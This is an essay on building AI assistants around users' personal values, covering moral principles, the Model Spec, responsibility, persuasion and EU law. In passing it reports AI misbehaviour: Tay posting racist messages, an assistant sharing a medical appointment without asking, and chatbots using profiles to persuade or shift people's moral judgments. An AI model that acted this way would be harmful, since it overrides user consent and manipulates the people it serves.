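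Most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery, so it would be unacceptable to repair the logic by adding a premise that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse by imitating Twitter users, and it posted racist and misogynistic messages after some of them did. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did better because the people it observed kept politely to the right, but on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle. In both cases, the outcome depended on whose behaviour the designers chose to copy, and that choice needed its own ethical justification.

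The same criticism applies to models of Moral Machine answers. The experiment left race out of its dilemmas, which kept racial bias out of the results. Kim and colleagues call this omission an ethical choice. They say it makes the results describe people's values inaccurately and leaves people's other preferences unexamined.

They propose that designers take principles from moral reasoning and use observation to find out whether an action satisfies them. One principle asks whether a plan would still work if everyone followed it:

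a plan passes if the agent can rationally believe that everyone with the same reasons could act this way while those reasons still held for her

Someone who steals a watch because she wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone stole under those conditions, shops would tighten security and she could no longer get away with it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip to arrive sooner would also fail if motorists would ignore sirens once all ambulance drivers did the same. Researchers can ask shop owners and motorists how they would react, but the answers are relevant only because of the principle.

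The test can reveal a fault in the driver's plan that her profile would not show. She charges at noon because solar power is plentiful then. If every owner did the same, demand could exceed the solar supply and her reason would no longer hold. A plan to charge whenever there is spare clean power would pass. The result depends on how she states her reasons, which is a weakness of the test, but here the test leads to a better instruction for the charger.

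Supporters of personal models can answer the objection with the narrower premise that a system acting for a user ought to follow her considered view where the law leaves a choice open and the choice is mainly hers. This premise is a moral claim, so drawing a moral conclusion from it involves no fallacy. It also does not require the user to be right. A patient may refuse an operation even if her doctor correctly thinks she is making a mistake, because the decision is hers. Similarly, the driver can be entitled to decide when her car charges even if she is not an expert on ethics.

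This is a good reply, but it assumes that morality leaves people some choices. Kim and colleagues include a principle that leaves very few. Among the plans that pass their other tests, an agent must choose one that she can rationally believe will bring the most total benefit to everyone affected. If noon charging did the most good overall, the neighbour who cares mainly about thrift would be wrong to charge at night. His preferences would count as evidence of what benefits him but would have no special authority. Most people's everyday morality is less demanding, and personal models of ethics make much more sense on that view.

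### The standards of a good assistant

Even where the user has authority, her preferences may be poor evidence of what she values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises what it calls the preferentist approach, which holds that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and that a rational agent maximises expected utility. On this view, a system aligned with one person should therefore satisfy her preferences, and one aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

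They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons. A record of the preferences leaves those reasons out, and this causes several problems:

- **Some options are hard to compare.** A single score assumes that everyone can say how much of one value would make up for the loss of another. Someone torn between her career and her neighbours may have no such exchange rate.
- **Preferences depend on context.** A person who rates how well an answer follows instructions has not said what would be good for her overall, so a model of those ratings may fail elsewhere.
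- **People adapt to their circumstances.** Someone with few opportunities may stop wanting more, and a system that satisfies her present wishes would help to keep her there.
- **Values can change without becoming better informed.** A person may take up a new way of life and come to care about different things. Neither her old preferences nor her new ones are then simply the correct ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade one value for another. Running a home charger is probably a similar task. Their main concern is a general assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over a long time.

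They propose that such an assistant should meet the standards of its role. A good assistant admits its uncertainty about what the user wants and does not assume that a preference from one setting applies in another. If a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values change without manipulating the user. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry user who wants to cause harm, and might refuse to help.

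In the residency question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's model recommended staying at home when it had no profile of the user and going when it had one. On this view, a good assistant might make neither recommendation. It could use her profile to recognise that the opportunity matters a great deal to her, ask who could deliver the neighbours' medication while she was away, and leave the decision to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want assistants to learn what each user prefers, but they treat this as separate from learning how to help that user.

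Roles matter even more at work. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that nurses may focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both professions share principles such as patient autonomy and avoiding harm. If a hospital's software followed the personal values of whoever was on duty, a patient's care could depend on the shift, which professional standards exist partly to prevent.

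The proposal's weakness is that somebody has to write the standards. If a company decides alone what makes a good assistant, it regains much of the power that personal models were meant to take from it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, and say that society has to settle the details. Li warns that such negotiation could add to existing inequalities, because some communities have fewer resources to take part.

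Richer profiles partly address the objection. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose Schwartz values because ratings and stylistic preferences are fragmentary and tied to particular situations, while values are supposed to apply across many. A designer can also score each value separately, so that conflicts stay visible, or describe a person's values in words that she can correct.

But a score for nature does not show why someone cares about it. A person who thinks it wrong to destroy a forest that nobody visits could get the same score as a person who loves hiking, yet want different things from a planning app. Li describes a related distinction between thin values, which come with little justification, and thick ones, which include enough information to assess whether they should guide behaviour. Systems that follow thin values may promote habits that began in addiction or manipulation. By this standard,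 a list of 19 numbers is thin, and a written profile that includes the person's reasons is thicker.

A user's profile cannot show how much authority a system should give it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh treat Schwartz values as descriptions of what motivates people, none of them inherently good or bad. That is sensible for measurement, but a system that acts on the profile must also distinguish ambitions it should support from those it should resist. The best design is probably a role-based assistant that uses a detailed profile as information about the person it serves.

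### Users whose values license harm

Some people value power over others or despise a particular group, and an accurate model of their values could make a system more dangerous. Kirk and colleagues propose limits at three levels. Their 2023 version specifies who should put each one into practice:

| Level | Who sets the limit | Who puts it into practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National or supranational authorities | The company that provides the model | No threats of violence or terrorist content |
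| Organisation | The company that provides the model or the application | The same company | One company allows far-left and far-right views, and another only centrist ones |
| User | The user | The system, within the other limits | Tone, reading level, values |

A lower level cannot override a higher one. Limits can require behaviour as well as forbid it. For example, a company could let users personalise a chatbot's politics but require the chatbot to present several views on contested topics.

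Suppose a manager gives great weight to power. If he asks for a message threatening an employee with violence, the law should forbid it whatever his profile contains. If he wants help writing a humiliating performance review, the law may permit it, and the company has to decide whether to allow it. If he wants to prepare for a promotion interview, his ambition harms nobody and the system can support it. His profile is the same in all three cases, so the limits have to apply to what he asks the system to do.

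Kirk and colleagues suggest several philosophical grounds for the limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle could permit any personalisation that does not harm others. A philosopher who emphasises community more could restrict choices that weaken the common good. These views would set different limits, particularly for a chatbot that tells one user only what her political side believes. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not fully worked out which restrictions belong at which level.

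Limits set by a company also protect people only while users stay with that company. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can adapt an openly released model and run it without the original provider's restrictions. Legal limits apply more widely, but they are only as good as the law. Donati and colleagues accepted the same dependence on the law for soft ethics.

Limits on individual answers can also miss harms that build up across many users. A million people could each receive political advice that slightly favours what they already believe, with every answer well within the rules. Kirk and colleagues count this kind of polarisation among the risks to society. A company could detect it only by looking at the answers together, much as software can keep a feed politically balanced only by checking the posts as a group.

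### What OpenAI lets users change

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is structured much like these levels. It divides its rules into hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, and defaults, which they can. The hard rules mostly forbid help with catastrophic or physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority. A user cannot get help building a bomb by explaining that her values support it. The model should usually agree to insult her for fun if she asks, and it should help with a business plan for a tobacco company without demanding an ethical justification.

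Under OpenAI's defaults, a model may adjust its tone and style to cues in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instruction, so that the user can see any such change. This distinction matters for value profiles because a model could infer that a user prefers formal language, but it should not quietly change its account of the evidence on climate change because the user seems to value tradition.

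Personalised advice falls between the two. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt tells the model to favour certain values without naming them, so a user might mistake the advice for neutral. Turning on the feature could count as an explicit instruction, but the user may not realise how it affects a particular answer. A short label, such as "this advice gives priority to achievement", would make the influence visible.

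OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment where their instructions do not cover the situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection describes how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people prefer. Users direct the model's work within limits that OpenAI and developers set.

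Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A conflict between a user's remembered values and her latest request could easily be a difficult case.

Models also do not always follow the Spec. In OpenAI's tests, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A user's freedom to change the defaults and other people's protection from her choices both depend on how well the model follows the Spec.

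### Who answers for the settings

Contissa and colleagues argued for the ethical knob partly on the grounds that letting users choose a system's ethics settles who is responsible for its actions. But the user could then be held responsible for results she could not foresee, while the company that built the system escapes blame.

Suppose Ben's phone assistant shares his calendar with a travel service, and his employer learns of a medical appointment as a result. Ben never saw the decision to share it. The company that makes the assistant decided that sharing would score 10 for convenience, failed to treat medical appointments differently and let the assistant act without asking. The company could claim that Ben chose this because he had given convenience a weight of 0.9. He is responsible for caring more about convenience than privacy, but that doesn't mean he agreed to tell his employer about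 his health.

Holding a user responsible is fairer when she can see what her settings will do. A company could show her several decisions that moving a slider would change, and ask her before doing anything she could not undo. OpenAI similarly tells its models to minimise irreversible actions, keep actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises when acting on a user's behalf. An assistant that followed this guidance would have asked Ben before sharing the appointment.

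A record of each decision would help assign blame. It should include the user's weights at the time, the options and how the system scored them. An investigator could keep the weights, correct the scores and run the decision again. Suppose a faulty model of the grid gave night charging 0.9 on the environment and noon charging 0.2. With the driver's weights of 0.7 for the environment and 0.3 for thrift, night would win by 0.93 to 0.32. With the correct scores, noon wins by 0.81 to 0.44. Her values were the same both times, so the company's error caused the bad choice.

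This check would miss some of the company's failures. The scores could be right even if the weights came from a confusing questionnaire or a default that the user never noticed, so the investigator would also need to know how the company obtained the weights. Kirk and colleagues note that oversight is difficult when a system changes continually and behaves differently for each user. Companies should therefore keep old versions of the profile and the software.

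Some responsibility should stay with the operator whatever the user agrees to. The operator can test the system on thousands of people and see patterns that no single user could. It also profits from the system and can fix a fault for everyone. If a user's agreement removed all of the operator's responsibility, a company could add a long page of ethical settings mainly to protect itself, knowing that most people would click through it as they do with cookie notices.

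### A profile as a guide to persuasion

A value profile can reveal a person's religion or politics even if she never mentions either. An inferred profile can also be wrong. Kirk and colleagues describe research in which a model treated "I miss my mum" as evidence that the speaker values benevolence, and a remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as evidence that the speaker values power and conformity. A parent might reasonably object to that description, especially if an insurer or employer could see it.

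Storing the profile on the user's own device would reduce the risk of a leak, but her decisions could still reveal her values. Anyone who can see that the driver always waits for solar power, even when it costs more, can guess that she cares about the environment. The company would therefore have to protect the record of decisions as well as the profile.

The profile would also show a seller how to approach her. A company that wanted her to buy a larger battery could tell her about emissions and tell her thrifty neighbour about savings. Both claims might be true, but the company could still manipulate them through omission, for example by not telling her about the pollution from making the battery, or not telling her neighbour how many years it would take to pay for itself.

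Experiments do not yet show how much a value profile would add to a chatbot's power to persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had details such as its opponent's age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more afterwards were about 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those details, its advantage over people was not statistically significant. This suggests that the details helped, but a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other do not prove it.

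A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade, or prompting them to use more information, increased their influence much more than personalising the arguments did. Neither experiment used a Schwartz profile, so messages matched to someone's deepest values could work better, or could seem intrusive.

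In the relationship advice trial by Akbulut and colleagues, personalisation at first put people off, which supports the second possibility. But those chatbots were meant to help, and people might react differently to a skilled salesperson. In experiments by Lyu, Teng and their colleagues, chatbots shifted people's moral judgments just by arguing for a fixed position, so keeping value profiles away from chatbots would not remove the risk of persuasion.

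The best protection is to separate helping the user from selling to her. OpenAI has committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit her. It has also promised never to use its instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The second promise does not cover every application that other companies build on its models. Outsiders would find both promises hard to check without access to the company's instructions and training methods.

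### European rules on profiles and manipulation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, bars companies from processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception here is the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule can cover data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A record of how much a user values thrift would probably not count by itself, but a full profile that covered tradition and attitudes to authority might.

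Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person must be able to contest the result and have a human intervene. A company can use data about beliefs in these decisions only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 would cover refusing someone a loan because of her value profile, but choosing when to charge a car is too minor to qualify.

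A company that sells profiles to other companies may still be subject to this rule. In 2023 the court held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold value scores to employers.

The EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025, with fines available since 2 August that year. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, a list that does not include strong moral convictions. A company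 that sold the driver an unnecessary battery by appealing to her concern for the climate would probably not break either rule, unless it deceived her and did her significant harm.

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, including new wording for Article 22, so designers should check the text in force before relying on these details.

The Digital Services Act sets a simpler rule for advertising on online platforms. Since February 2024, it has forbidden them to target advertisements using profiles based on the specially protected kinds of data. With a user's explicit consent, a platform could use a profile that reveals her religious beliefs to rank her friends' posts, but not to choose her advertisements.
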